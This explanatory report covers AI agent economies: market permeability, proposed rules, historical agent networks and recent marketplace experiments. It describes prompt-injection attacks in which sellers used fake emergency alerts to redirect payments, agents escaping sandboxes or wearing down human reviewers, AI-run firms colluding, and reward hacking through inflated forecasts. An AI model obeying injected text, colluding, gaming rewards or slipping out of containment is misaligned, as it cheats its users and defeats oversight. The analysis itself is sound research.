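These blocks mostly change where agents can shop. If Muse can't buy a pushchair from Amazon, its user can order one there herself, or Muse can try another shop. In both cases the user's dollars go to a business in the human economy.

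Shops that block agents would make the agent economy much less permeable only if so many did it that agents could buy little except from each other. A collapse in prices among agents would then have fewer ways to reach ordinary shoppers. This isolation could develop without a plan, since each shop would be protecting its own business. But people would have less reason to give money to agents that couldn't buy what they wanted, so the resulting economy would probably be isolated and small.

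### Accounts that agents can't hold

An AI agent is neither a person nor a company, so it can't open a bank account in its own name. It has to use its principal's account, which tends to tie it more closely to the human economy. Amazon's complaint about stored login details arises from this arrangement. Constantin notes that Meta had already said, when it launched Muse, that anything a user shares goes into secure storage, where the agent can use it without seeing it.

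Blockchains are different because any program can create an address and receive tokens there. Turning those tokens into dollars in a bank is harder, because someone usually has to go through a company that checks its customers' identities. A principal can do this for an agent, but an agent whose principal had died or lost interest might go on earning and spending tokens that nobody ever exchanged for dollars.

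That would be an exception to the premise that principals withdraw the gains. But the agent would have to pay for servers and the use of an AI model, and the companies selling those pay wages and electricity bills in ordinary money. Its income would still reach people, though not its owner.

### Services that only agents buy

Hardly anyone would buy a single database query for two cents by hand. In *The Agentic Economy*, Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues (2025) expect agents to make such purchases much more common, because software removes the hassle of paying. An assistant could pay for each use of two music services instead of subscribing to both. It could also pay a newspaper's agent for a version of an article that leaves out what its user has already read.

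A market for such things could be hard for a person to enter. It might have no web page or customer service, and its prices might mean little to anyone who isn't buying in bulk. This is probably the closest example in existing trade of the practical difficulty that Tomašev and colleagues have in mind.

The separation is only at the point of sale, though. Journalists did the reporting, and a person eventually reads the article. The premise that agents buy things people also want should also cover things made from inputs people also want. Agents' most common purchase on x402 is the use of another AI model, which needs chips and electricity. If agents' demand raised the price of running models, a student with a chatbot subscription might pay more too. She would also find it harder to see why, because she doesn't trade in the market where the price rose.

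### Walled gardens and the web of agents

"Open" can also describe which agents may deal with each other. Rothschild and colleagues at Microsoft Research focus on this sense, and they distinguish unscripted from unrestricted communication. Communication is unscripted if agents can discuss whatever a deal requires in ordinary language. Better AI models and shared protocols make this possible. It is unrestricted if any agent may deal with any other, which depends on market structure and governance.

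Their example of a business that would benefit from unscripted communication is a caterer. Caterers sell a highly customisable service, but their websites often have only a basic contact form, and a person follows up any unusual request. A customer's agent and a caterer's agent could agree on a menu, account for allergies and set a delivery time in one conversation. If the caterer's agent answered only the users of one company's platform, that conversation would be unscripted but restricted. Meta created such a restriction in March 2025, when it gave businesses on Facebook and Instagram free service agents that only users of its platforms could reach.

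Most of the agents that Rothschild and colleagues surveyed in 2025 could not have had such a conversation. Some, like Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus, served customers of a single company and had no interface for other agents. Others worked across many sites by pointing and clicking as a person would. The researchers warned that this could create adversarial relationships with businesses, especially those that earn money from advertising. Amazon sued Perplexity later that year.

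They expect agents that deal with each other directly to replace both kinds, and they describe two forms the resulting market could take. In an "agentic walled garden", a large firm gives assistants away but restricts which other agents they can deal with, much as app stores control which programs can be installed on a phone. The firm can keep out fraudulent services, make good ones easier to find and insure users against an agent's mistakes. It can also use its position to take a large share of the profits. People might end up with one assistant for work and another for home, and have trouble coordinating them.

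The alternative is an open "web of agents", in which consumers and businesses own and manage their agents and any agent can transact with any other. Assistants would act like web browsers, and service agents like websites. This could increase competition, but companies and governments would have to agree on standards. Agents would also need reliable ways to find each other and decide whom to trust, which a walled garden's owner would otherwise provide. Platforms might still survive as intermediaries that settle disputes or sell trip insurance, but they would probably earn less from it because customers could switch easily.

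Rothschild and colleagues don't predict which form will win. The blocks at Amazon and eBay suggest large shops prefer walled gardens, at least for now. But money can still flow in and out of a walled garden that restricts agents. Customers pay Amazon with money they earned elsewhere, and sellers spend their earnings elsewhere. Amazon even sends its customers' money to other shops. Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* describes how Amazon now displays products it doesn't carry and has AI agents buy them.

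Project Deal shows the difference between access and permeability, because all four runs had the same limit on entry but only one was permeable. Conversely, a web of agents could admit every agent and still be nearly sealed if the agents traded only with play money.

Restricting access can still change how failures spread. If a faulty update made every assistant in one walled garden overpay for flights, users of other gardens might be spared, but everyone in that garden would be exposed at once because they all depend on the same owner. Restricting access might therefore contain some failures and make others larger, and which effect dominates would depend on how big the gardens were.

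### How much of the default claim stands

The premises about money and principals are the strongest. None of the three barriers stops people from funding agents or companies from turning what agents pay them into ordinary income. Abandoned agents are an exception, but they would still have to pay their suppliers. Tomašev and colleagues define permeability by whether events on one side affect the other, so they seem right to expect unplanned growth to lead to a permeable economy. The strength of those effects would depend on how much agents trade and how much their purchases overlap with people's.

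The premise that agents trade on platforms built for people is true of how agents began to shop, but a platform's owner can exclude them, and Amazon and eBay have started to do so. An unplanned agent economy could therefore become a set of platforms that are closed to most outside agents but still let dollars move freely in and out. Excluding agents this way probably wouldn't contain a financial crisis. Insulating the human economy would require limiting how much money passes through, and Amazon's commercial reasons for deciding whose agents may shop there don't extend to that.

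## What rules could an agent economy have from the start?

An economy designed in advance could limit how much money flows in and out and set rules for who answers for an agent, what the agent may do and what happens if it cheats. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose many such rules in *Distributional AGI Safety*. Most of these researchers had also worked on *Virtual Agent Economies*, which discusses currencies and budgets for agents.

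Besides fraud and crashes, the researchers worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that could do any task people routinely do. They think it might first arise as a group of more limited agents that hire each other for the skills they lack. Nobody would have set out to build it, and people might not notice it straight away. If those agents met in a market, the market's rules would be a way to control the group as a whole. The researchers don't expect any single rule to hold, so they combine many, which helps only if the rules fail for different reasons.

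### Getting in

Suppose a surveying firm owns an agent that sells flood-risk reports on houses. Its customers are other agents, which work for mortgage lenders and home buyers.

A market could require each agent to have a cryptographic key, listed in the market's directory and linked to the verified legal identity of the firm that owns the agent. The keys of any helper agents the agent creates would also be linked to that firm. Without these links, one owner can pose as many sellers. In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), a simulation of AI-run marketplaces, a deceptive seller floods the market with misleading listings from identities that each have their own reputation. If the market linked those identities to their owner, it could ban them all at once. But the owner could avoid this by registering each identity under a different shell company, so the rule depends on how well the market checks who controls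 each firm.

Showing identities to other traders can have side effects. In some runs of *Diagon* (2026), a test market for AI agents' work, agents could see which model family their counterparts belonged to. They then traded much less with other families, and neither the quality of the work nor the agents' wealth improved as expected. The agents saw model families rather than owners' names, but the result is still a reason to let investigators search the directory without showing every entry to every buyer.

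Next, the agent needs a safety certificate. A tester might hide an instruction in a web page to report every house as safe, then check that the surveyor's agent ignores it. Tomašev and colleagues want minimum standards against such attacks, with new tests from time to time as testing improves. They hope certified agents could charge more, since careful agents might otherwise lose business to cheaper ones. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) would also tie an agent's spending limit to the level of its certificate, though it leaves enforcement details to later work.

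Certificates are unreliable if the tester has a reason to be lenient. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal standard when the true figures were typically higher. In a two-year experiment, the researchers changed some of the audit arrangements to give auditors a reason to be accurate. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited cut their emissions. An agent market that let owners hire their own testers would probably produce similarly lenient reports.

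The agent also registers a role. A "data analyst" might have access to map and rainfall databases but no permission to run code on other firms' servers. If someone hijacks the agent, the role limits the damage. But agents with different roles could still work together to do something none of them is allowed to do alone. For example, an analyst might find a weakness in a lender's system and pay a "code executor" to exploit it. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore split the market into sections and send requests between them through a monitored gateway. This would make dangerous combinations harder, but it would also slow down useful ones.

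### Putting up a deposit

An agent economy could require an agent to put a deposit in escrow, where neither side can access it, before taking on high-stakes work. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the deposit would go to the injured party or to an insurance pool.

One might expect the agent's reputation to keep it honest without a deposit. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, show why it may not. A good reputation brings in future business, which the agent would lose by cheating. But customers also entrust more money to an agent with a good reputation, so it has more to steal. In the simplest case of their model, where reputation hardly changes from one job to the next, an agent that stays honest can expect

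(f − aκ)v / (1 − β)

and an agent that cheats now can expect

(θ − κ)v + R.

Here v is the business the agent handles in each period, f is the share it keeps by working honestly, and θ is the share it could take by cheating. The deposit is a share κ of the business, and a is the cost of tying up each deposited dollar for one period. The agent values a dollar next period at β dollars now. R is the value of starting again under a new identity.

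Suppose the surveyor's agent takes in $1,000 a month and keeps $50 after paying for data and computing. It could keep the whole $1,000 once by sending made-up reports. If it counts a dollar next month as 90 cents today, its honest profits are worth $50 / 0.1 = $500, so it does better by cheating. Doubling its business would increase the advantage of cheating from $500 to $1,000.

Adding an $800 deposit that costs $8 a month to tie up makes honest work worth $42 / 0.1 = $420 and cheating worth $200 plus the value of a new identity. Honesty is more profitable unless that identity is worth more than $220, so the deposit works best alongside the identity rule, which makes new identities hard to get. However, the deposit takes about a sixth of the honest agent's profit.

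Someone also has to decide whether a report was negligent. For simple tasks, a smart contract (a program on a blockchain that pays out when set conditions hold) can check the result automatically. Assessing a flood-risk report takes judgement, so Tomašev and colleagues propose that an AI judge decide whether it passes.

*SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 existing systems and standards for trade among agents and found that none fully guaranteed that accepted work met the agreed requirements. Seven offered a guarantee that was limited or relied on extra assumptions, and five offered none. An escrow contract can run exactly as written and still pay for a worthless report if the authorised evaluator approves it. Evaluators can also refuse to approve good work, and in two of the systems sellers had no assured way around a refusal.

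Adding more judges may not help much. If the agent and all its judges run on the same model, or rely on the same outdated flood map, they are likely to make the same mistake. The safety tests and the overseers could share that mistake, and then the layers of protection would fail together.

### Small charges and automatic halts

Once the agent starts trading, it pays a tiny charge on each interaction, such as a tenth of a cent, so asking ten thousand suppliers for a quote costs $10. Without the charge, it could send all those requests at almost no cost, or wear down a seller with endless counter-offers. If every agent did this, the market would clog up and might be more prone to sudden crashes.

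Tomašev and colleagues also propose charging agents for specific kinds of harm. An agent that fills a shared database with text that is 95% redundant would pay a high fee, because it makes searching slower and less accurate for everyone, while an agent that adds something new would pay little. They admit that redundancy is sometimes useful, so the fee would need a different formula for each kind of problem.

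Any such charge may drive traders elsewhere. Sweden introduced a 0.5% tax on share trades in 1984, and roughly half of trading moved to London, according to the trade-press article *French transaction tax loophole could prompt tougher European regimes*. Bond trading fell by 85%, though the tax on it was only 0.03%. Campbell and Froot (1993), in *International experiences with securities transaction taxes*, explain that Sweden was in effect taxing the use of Swedish brokers, which gave traders a reason to use foreign ones. Coelho (2014), in *Dodging Robin Hood*, found very large avoidance responses to the taxes France and Italy introduced in 2012 and 2013. An agent that could reach an untaxed market would probably switch even more easily than a stockbroker.

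Circuit breakers deal with trouble that spreads too fast for people to stop. After a storm, hundreds of lenders' agents might all order flood reports and push up prices, which could set off other agents that trade on price changes. A monitoring program would detect the jump in transactions and slow the fastest traders or charge them more. If that failed, it could pause all non-essential trade until overseers had found the cause.

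China tried a blunter circuit breaker on its stock market in January 2016, stopping trading for the rest of the day after a move of more than 7%. Regulators scrapped it after four trading days (Cendrowski, 2016, *Another Day of Improvisations in China's Markets*). The Chinese regulator admitted that the mechanism had amplified volatility, according to BOFIT (2016), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. The threshold may have been too low, since it would have stopped trading 20 times in the previous summer. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts also delayed the market's adjustment to new prices.

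More generally, people who expect a trading halt sell early to avoid getting stuck, and their selling brings the halt closer. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, derive this "magnet effect" from a model of trading and find support for it in market data. AI agents might react the same way, but faster.

Tomašev and colleagues would keep some triggers secret and change them over time, because agents could otherwise learn to trade just below a known limit. Secrecy might also weaken the magnet effect. But owners would find it hard to plan around secret limits or to tell whether a halt had been fair.

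Public rules can work if something enforces them. In *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), pairs of AI-run firms decided how much of several products to make. Firms in this kind of market can collude by each leaving some products to the other. With no rules, severe collusion occurred in 50% of the 90 runs. A written ban did not reliably reduce it. When a program monitored the public market results and imposed penalties from a published list, severe collusion fell to 5.6%. This suggests that written rules without enforcement would do little in a designed economy, though a market with thousands of agents would be much harder to monitor than one with two firms.

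Enforcement also gives power to whoever controls it. *AgentCity* (2026) proposes that people write basic rules that agents can't change, so agents couldn't vote away a limit they disliked. But anyone who took control of the enforcement system could still use it against the participants.

### The leakage problem

The surveyor's agent has now written its report, and a lender wants to use it. In the proposal, the market has no direct connection to the open internet, the banking system or critical infrastructure such as power grids. Data comes in through approved channels, and a person checks what goes out before it has an effect. Someone therefore has to check the report before the lender can use it.

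Tomašev and colleagues call this difficulty the leakage problem. A lender pays for the report because it helps the lender decide who gets a mortgage. A false report could influence the same decision and leave a family with a house that floods. Computer code, payments and advice are also valuable because they change something outside the market, and a dangerous group of agents could use any of them to get out of the market or gain influence. Blocking any of these channels would remove its benefit along with the risk.

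Human reviewers would soon have too much to check. If the market produced 10,000 reports a day and each took three minutes to check, the work would take 500 hours a day, the full-time work of more than 60 people. A group of capable agents could also overload the reviewers on purpose, or learn what persuades them. *Virtual Agent Economies* suggests letting programs do the first round of checks and sending only unusual or high-stakes cases to people. Those programs would have to recognise a harmful plan even when agents had split it into harmless-looking pieces.

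Agents may also be able to leave without passing through the market's gate. The surveying firm runs its agent on its own computers, which are connected to the internet. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore put each agent in its own sandbox inside the larger one, but they concede that strictly containing a single agent may not be fully achievable. AI agents escaped from test environments in 2026, and *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) cites a case in which escaped OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

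No setting of the gate removes this conflict. Tomašev and colleagues recommend pilots on narrow tasks, and these could show which gates work. But a gate that works for flood reports may not work for software, because a reviewer can read every line of a program and still miss what it does.

### A separate currency

Money can spread problems between an agent economy and the human economy even if the two are otherwise kept separate. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents could trade in their own currency, which people could exchange for ordinary money only under supervision.

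Suppose users hold agent credits worth $10 million, and the exchange pays out at most $100,000 a day. If prices among agents collapsed, users couldn't all cash out at once, and overseers would have time to look for the cause. If the agents traded in dollar stablecoins instead, the full $10 million could leave the agent economy within minutes.

The protection is only partial. The owners would still be poorer, and a firm that was counting on its credits to pay staff would be in trouble even though no dollars had moved. A daily limit could itself start a rush, since anyone who expected a queue would want to be at the front. People could also avoid the official exchange by selling credits to each other privately.

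The designers of community currencies, which groups or towns issue to encourage local trade or volunteering, face a similar choice. Some propose banning exchange to keep the benefits local, and a milder version allows a small amount. Tomašev and colleagues see a further advantage in many specialised agent currencies, because a failure in one might not affect agents that use another. But each extra currency would make trade between the groups more awkward.

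The issuer of an agent economy's token may have interests of its own. In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, Ruan (2026), who works for the NetX Foundation, proposes an agent economy with deposits, penalties and a tax on monopolies, all based on a token called NETX.

### Equal budgets and the envy test

A separate currency would also let the designers decide how much each person starts with. Richer users can afford better agents and outbid everyone else, so an unplanned agent economy could make inequality worse. Tomašev and colleagues suggest an alternative based on a thought experiment by the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in which shipwreck survivors divide up an island by auction, each with the same number of clamshells to spend. In an agent economy, every user would get the same number of credits, and their agents would bid for shared resources such as computing time and data.

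Under Dworkin's envy test, a division is fair if nobody would prefer someone else's bundle, including any money left over, to their own.

Suppose users A and B have 100 credits each, and unspent credits keep their value. A dataset and a slot on a powerful computer are for sale. A values the slot at 70 credits and the dataset at 30, while B values the slot at 40 and the dataset at 60. Their agents submit sealed bids, and the winner pays what it bid.

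The slot sells first, and A's agent gets it for 41 credits, one more than it is worth to B. A now has 59 credits left, so B's agent can be sure of winning the dataset by bidding 60. B ends up with 40 unspent credits and a dataset worth 60, or 100 in all. B doesn't envy A, because A's bundle would be worth only 99 to B: 40 for the slot plus 59 credits. A doesn't envy B either, because A's own bundle is worth 129 to A and B's would be worth 70.

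If B instead has a weaker agent that loses track of A's budget and bids 80, B still gets the dataset but has only 20 credits left. B values this bundle at 80 and A's at 99, so B would rather have A's. The result is unfair by Dworkin's standard, even though both users started with equal budgets and the slot and the dataset went to the same people as before.

An auction rule under which the winner pays only the second-highest bid would prevent this mistake. B's agent could then bid 80 and pay no more than the 59 credits that A has left. But the rule wouldn't help if a weak agent bid too low and lost the dataset.

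Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that more capable agents may bid better and get more out of whatever they buy. Equal budgets remove only the advantage of having more money. The scheme would also leave out people who have no agent or don't want one.

A system of equal starting budgets would also have to stop people from claiming several budgets under false names. Each claimant would have to prove that they were a real person who had not already claimed one. Some existing systems do this by scanning irises, and others have verified members vouch for newcomers. The exchange of dollars for credits would need limits, because a rich user who could buy unlimited credits would soon undo the equal start.

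### Mission economies

In what Tomašev and colleagues call a mission economy, the market rewards agents for advancing a goal the public has chosen, such as cutting pollution, whereas equal budgets leave users to choose their own goals. The idea comes from the economist Mariana Mazzucato's work on how governments can direct markets towards large social aims.

A university might pay the agents that manage its buildings in credits for the electricity they save. The library's agent could then pay the laboratory's agent to run its machines at night. Tomašev and colleagues think agents might be easier to coordinate this way than people, whose motives are more complicated, because designers can build the reward into the currency and have software check the results.

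They also concede that in many areas missions have yet to deliver what their supporters hoped for, and they cite five criticisms that Kirchherr and colleagues published in 2023:

- Normativity bias means treating the goal as obviously good and simpler than it is. Saving electricity might not be worth ruining an experiment.
- Top-down governance relies on a central authority that may be badly informed or too close to private interests.
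- Stakeholder monotony means that the same few kinds of organisation take part, while charities and local groups get little credit for what they do.
- Winner-picking happens when the measure of success favours one solution. If the university paid only for new batteries, nobody would bother to insulate a roof.
- Unintended consequences can set one mission against another, as when an environmental policy holds back growth in poorer countries.

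Most of these objections concern how people choose the goal and measure progress, so using agents doesn't answer them. Agents might even make the measurement problem worse. If the university paid for savings relative to a forecast, an agent could earn credits by inflating the forecast. Tomašev and colleagues warn about this kind of reward hacking, in which an AI system gets the reward without doing what its designers wanted.

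### Which rules need a separate economy?

Most of the rules for the surveyor's agent would work in an ordinary market. Any shop could require the agents it deals with to have a verified owner, a safety certificate or a deposit, whatever currency they use. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* similarly proposes that companies that provide agents register promises about what their agents won't do. A customer could ask to see the promises before signing a contract.

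Better checks on finished work wouldn't need a new economy either. Sun and colleagues point out that the payment protocols AP2, x402 and MPP only authorise payments, but buyers and sellers could add an evaluator and an escrow account and keep trading in dollars.

A single marketplace can also charge its traders or halt their trading, but Sweden's experience suggests that many will leave if they can trade elsewhere. Stopping a cascade is harder because it requires a common authority that can halt all the linked markets at once, though it doesn't necessarily require a separate currency.

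Gates and exchange limits need a boundary because they work by controlling what crosses it. Equal budgets need one too, or money from outside will make them unequal again. A mission needs a boundary only if its rewards are in its own currency, and a government could offer the same rewards in dollars.

The case for a separate economy therefore has to rest on containing crashes and dangerous capabilities, or on giving people more equal bargaining power. Better rules in existing markets would be enough to protect against ordinary cheats.

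## What happened when people built agent markets on purpose?

People have designed markets for software agents since at least the 1980s. The earliest design was never built, and a commercial network in the 1990s closed after less than two years. More recent experiments produced detailed results, but their organisers supplied the traders. None of these projects tried to contain a financial crash, so they mostly test whether a purpose-built agent market can work at all, not the stronger case for a separate economy.

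### Agoric computing

A computer's operating system normally decides which program gets the processor and for how long. In *Markets and Computation* (1988), Mark Miller of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto and Eric Drexler of MIT proposed that programs buy that time instead. They called such a system "agoric", from *agora*, the Greek for a meeting and market place.

In one version of the system, the owners of machines charge programs for storage and processor time. Each program passes its costs on to whoever it serves and can add a royalty for its author. For example, a program that checks bridge designs might spend three cents on processor time and one cent on another program's calculations, then charge the engineer five cents, leaving one cent for its author.

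Miller and Drexler illustrate the use of prices with two jobs that compete for a fast computer. One job proves theorems and has high priority, but would run almost as well on a slower machine. The other simulates fluid flow and needs the fast computer's special hardware. A priority scheduler gives the fast machine to the theorem prover. In a market, the simulation could pay the theorem prover to move. *Incentive Engineering* (1988), a companion paper, works out how to auction processor time and how programs could negotiate over storage.

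Miller and Drexler's royalties would also have charged people for each use of a program, which is roughly how agents now buy data through x402. In 1988 an occasional user paid as much for a program as someone who ran it all day, and anyone who built a program out of five others might have had to pay five licence fees. Charging per use would work only if users couldn't copy the program, so Miller and Drexler suggested running it on a remote computer or in a sealed box that erased its memory if someone tampered with it.

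This market would have been deliberately permeable to the human economy. Authors would have received their royalties there, and a program that needed human judgement could have hired a person.

Miller and Drexler asked why nobody had built an agoric system if it was such a good idea. They thought the need wasn't pressing because programmers could still manage large systems without markets. In a small system, the overhead of accounting and haggling would outweigh the savings. Researchers on the big academic networks also shared software for reputation instead of money. Miller and Drexler expected the need for markets to grow as networks did. These reasons plausibly explain why a good idea could have gone unbuilt, but they aren't evidence that the idea was good. Since nobody had built the system, there is no record of whether anyone would have joined it.

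### AT&T's electronic town square

General Magic, a Silicon Valley company founded in 1990, put agents into a commercial product. Its Telescript language let the network copy an agent's program and current state to another computer, where the agent kept running. *General Magic's Telescript Technologies at Heart of Next-Generation Electronic Services (1994)* described agents that would do jobs ranging from sorting mail to shopping.

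The telephone company AT&T built the first network to use Telescript and called it PersonaLink. According to AT&T (1994), it opened on 28 September 1994 to owners of a handheld device from Sony, at an introductory price of $9.95 a month. At first, the agents mostly handled mail. They could screen messages by sender or subject, or find a subscriber's address from a name.

Shops were due to open later that year in a part of the network called Market Square. AT&T named four, which were to sell flowers, computer products, novelty gifts and software, and information from the LEXIS/NEXIS databases. Shopping agents would help subscribers choose and buy, and later versions would book travel. In a joint announcement with AT&T, General Magic's chief executive, Marc Porat, called the launch a "significant down payment" on an electronic marketplace.

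Only people with a Telescript device could subscribe to PersonaLink, so the planned shops could sell only to them. But subscribers could send mail through a gateway to the Internet and other networks, and could also write to almost any fax machine in the world.

By April 1996 PersonaLink had "failed to attract much business", according to the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T May Unplug PersonaLink Network* (1996), and it was still the only commercial online service using Telescript. In July AT&T (1996) told customers that it would close the service on 30 August as part of a move from proprietary networks to the Internet. The announcement described PersonaLink as a messaging service and didn't mention shops. Other software would let owners of the handheld devices browse the web on them for the first time. By then General Magic had also moved Telescript to open Internet standards.

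AT&T controlled who could enter, how they traded and how they paid, but not what its customers and merchants could do elsewhere. A florist on the web could sell to anyone with a browser, while a florist in Market Square would have needed customers who had bought a particular kind of device. This was probably a serious disadvantage for PersonaLink. But the device was also new, the shops were slow to arrive and the agents were limited, so the closed design alone may not explain why PersonaLink failed.

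### Fourteen cities and few shops

The Agentcities network of the early 2000s linked computers that hosted agents at universities and companies, including the Swiss university EPFL, Queen Mary in London, Fujitsu and Motorola. It had no single owner. *The Agentcities Network Architecture*, by Willmott, Dale and colleagues, describes an open network meant to support research and commercial uses. An agent would combine services from several providers to meet a user's goal. To plan an evening out, for instance, it might book a theatre seat through one provider and a restaurant table through another.

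The agents communicated using standards from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), founded in 1996. Each message had a declared type, such as a request or a proposal, with formal rules about what it meant. An October 2001 directory entry at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC, 2005) lists platforms for 14 cities running eight implementations of the standard. A sister project tried to attract more users with information days, technical support and a competition, according to CORDIS, the European Union's research information service.

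Researchers tested combined services on the live Agentcities network and demonstrated them in Melbourne and Milan in 2003, and Agentcities was one of eight finalists for the Descartes Prize (CORDIS). But the services were still prototypes. The researchers planned to keep the servers available, but regular upgrades depended on new projects (CORDIS).

Following the FIPA standard wasn't enough to make agents understand each other. Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues trace three decades of such attempts in *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2026). They report that Agentcities agents needed extra agreements, made outside the system, before they could work together. For example, two restaurants' agents might both send correctly formed proposals but describe a table for four in incompatible ways. FIPA's elaborate conversations were also a poor fit for the web, where each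 request is simple and stands alone.

The agents in Agentcities also had little to use. The team that ran the Budapest node, at the Hungarian research institute SZTAKI, attributed this to the lack of a link between agents in laboratories and information on the public Internet. Agentcities was therefore nearly closed, although its founders wanted it to be open. The SZTAKI team designed a gateway to let FIPA agents read ordinary web sources.

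It was a testbed, so its failure to become a market wasn't a commercial one like PersonaLink's. But it shows that a shared language and open entry aren't enough to produce trade.

### Did the early systems fail because agents couldn't pay?

Petrova and colleagues argue that open agent systems are unlikely to grow without a way to pay the people who provide and maintain services. In their account, FIPA's designers never connected agents' contracts to a payment system. They give a similar explanation for the Semantic Web, an attempt in the 2000s to label web content so that programs could reason about it, saying that labelling was expensive and nobody had found a business model to cover the cost. They credit Visa, Mastercard and Stripe with supplying the missing payment layer in 2025.

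This fits Agentcities well enough. As a history of the whole period it is too broad, because several people had worked on payment:

- Miller and Drexler put royalties at the centre of their design. They also describe an earlier scheme by the computer scientist Ivan Sutherland, in which users bid tokens on paper for blocks of computer time.
- *Economic Markets as a Means of Open Mobile-Agent Systems* proposed that computers hosting visiting agents should earn revenue, which their users could spend on launching agents of their own.
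- AT&T billed PersonaLink's subscribers by credit card and had signed up merchants.

Most of these were proposals or internal currencies, so Petrova and colleagues could reply that none gave an open agent system access to ordinary money. PersonaLink, which wasn't an open system, did have that access and still closed, so a way to pay is clearly not sufficient.

An open network can grow without payment built into its protocols, provided that money reaches the people who run it in some other way. The web grew for decades while HTTP's payment status code, 402, went unused. Advertisers paid for many sites, and shops took card numbers through ordinary forms.

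Petrova and colleagues also give another explanation, which seems at least as important. They say the main bottleneck was the agents, which lacked the general reasoning to do anything valuable enough to justify adopting complicated standards. An agent from 1994 could sort mail by sender, but it couldn't have judged whether to replace sold-out roses with carnations, and no payment system would have fixed that. By 2025 AI models had removed much of this obstacle, so newer experiments could test the market itself.

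### Magentic Marketplace

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft researchers built with a colleague at Arizona State University. Assistant agents shopped on behalf of fictional customers, and service agents sold on behalf of fictional businesses. The researchers simulated two trades, Mexican restaurants and building contractors, and used two market sizes, the larger with 100 customers and 300 businesses.

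The rules were minimal. An agent registered with a central server, which gave it a set of possible actions: search, send a message, send an order proposal, pay, or collect its incoming messages. The researchers let any assistant contact any business to avoid creating a closed platform. There were no refunds or reviews.

Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as parking or live music. The researchers measured the customer's gain from a purchase as

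U = V × F − P

where P is the price and V is what meeting the whole request is worth to the customer, set at twice the average price of the items. F is 1 if the business meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any.

Suppose a customer wants tacos and parking, tacos cost $20 on average, and getting both is worth $40 to the customer. Paying $18 at a restaurant with parking gains the customer $22, while paying $15 at one without parking loses the customer $15, because tacos alone don't meet the request. An assistant that picks the lowest price without asking about parking can therefore do worse than one that buys nothing.

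Agents built on leading models usually managed to ask, and with an ordinary keyword search they produced larger total gains than a shopper who chose either at random or by lowest price among restaurants with the right dishes. When the researchers instead gave each assistant the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible total. The agents could handle the conversations and payments, but had more trouble finding the right seller.

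More choice made the results worse. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this didn't improve its choices.

Bansal and colleagues suspect that the assistants' tendency to accept the first offer was part of the cause. In a separate test, assistants chose the first proposal they received between 60% and 100% of the time, and rarely chose the third. The researchers estimate that replying first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, though it was only about 4.5-fold for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market. There, the model chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time. The order of the search results made little difference to the leading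 models.

Taking the first offer does no harm if the offers are equally good, which may be why the assistants did so well when they had only three excellent matches to choose from. With a hundred sellers to choose from, the first reply is more likely to come from a poor match. Sellers would also learn that replying faster brings in more business than improving their food. A market could remove the advantage of speed by holding all offers until a deadline.

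### Fake awards and false alarms

The researchers also let some businesses cheat in their descriptions. One claimed to be in the Michelin guide. Others invented customer reviews or warned of food poisoning at nearby restaurants. Two more used prompt injection, which is text disguised as a system instruction to take control of the agent reading it. The stronger version was a fake emergency alert that a named rival had closed because of E. coli and the FBI was investigating the rest.

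Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by these manipulations. The injected instructions often led GPT-4o and two smaller open models to send every payment to the cheating seller. Fake awards and reviews also worked on the two small models. Another open model, Qwen3-14B, had trouble even with honest sellers, sometimes quitting before it paid and sometimes continuing to buy for no apparent reason.

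These results are hard to apply to a market with better rules because there were no reviews or refunds. Buyers' agents had no independent record to check a claimed award against, and a business that cheated lost nothing when a customer was disappointed. The agents also didn't learn from earlier purchases, so cheating one of them didn't hurt a business's chances with the next. Newer models may also resist tricks that worked on models from 2025, but a market that admits any agent will also admit old and cheap ones, whose owners would be the easiest to cheat.

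### Opus against Haiku

Project Deal, Anthropic's office market, used 69 employees and their belongings instead of invented customers. The agents had no set bargaining procedure and had to find matches, make counteroffers and agree on prices in ordinary language. The market ran four times, but only one run was real, and in that run the agents listed more than 500 items. Before learning which run was real, the employees answered a survey about the results of all four. They rated most deals as fair, and 46% said they would pay for a similar service.

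Two of the runs also contained a secret experiment in which each employee had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. In the other two runs, every agent used Opus. Because the same people offered the same belongings each time, Anthropic could estimate what the better model was worth.

| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku |
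|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | about 2 more |
| Chance of selling a listed item | 6.6 percentage points higher (not statistically significant) |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Satisfaction with a deal, on a 7-point scale | 0.2 points higher (not statistically significant) |

The average item sold for about $20, so an Opus seller gained roughly 13%. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Opus also sold a laboratory-grown ruby for $65 after asking for $60 and attracting several bidders. Haiku asked for $40 and let a buyer talk it down to $35.

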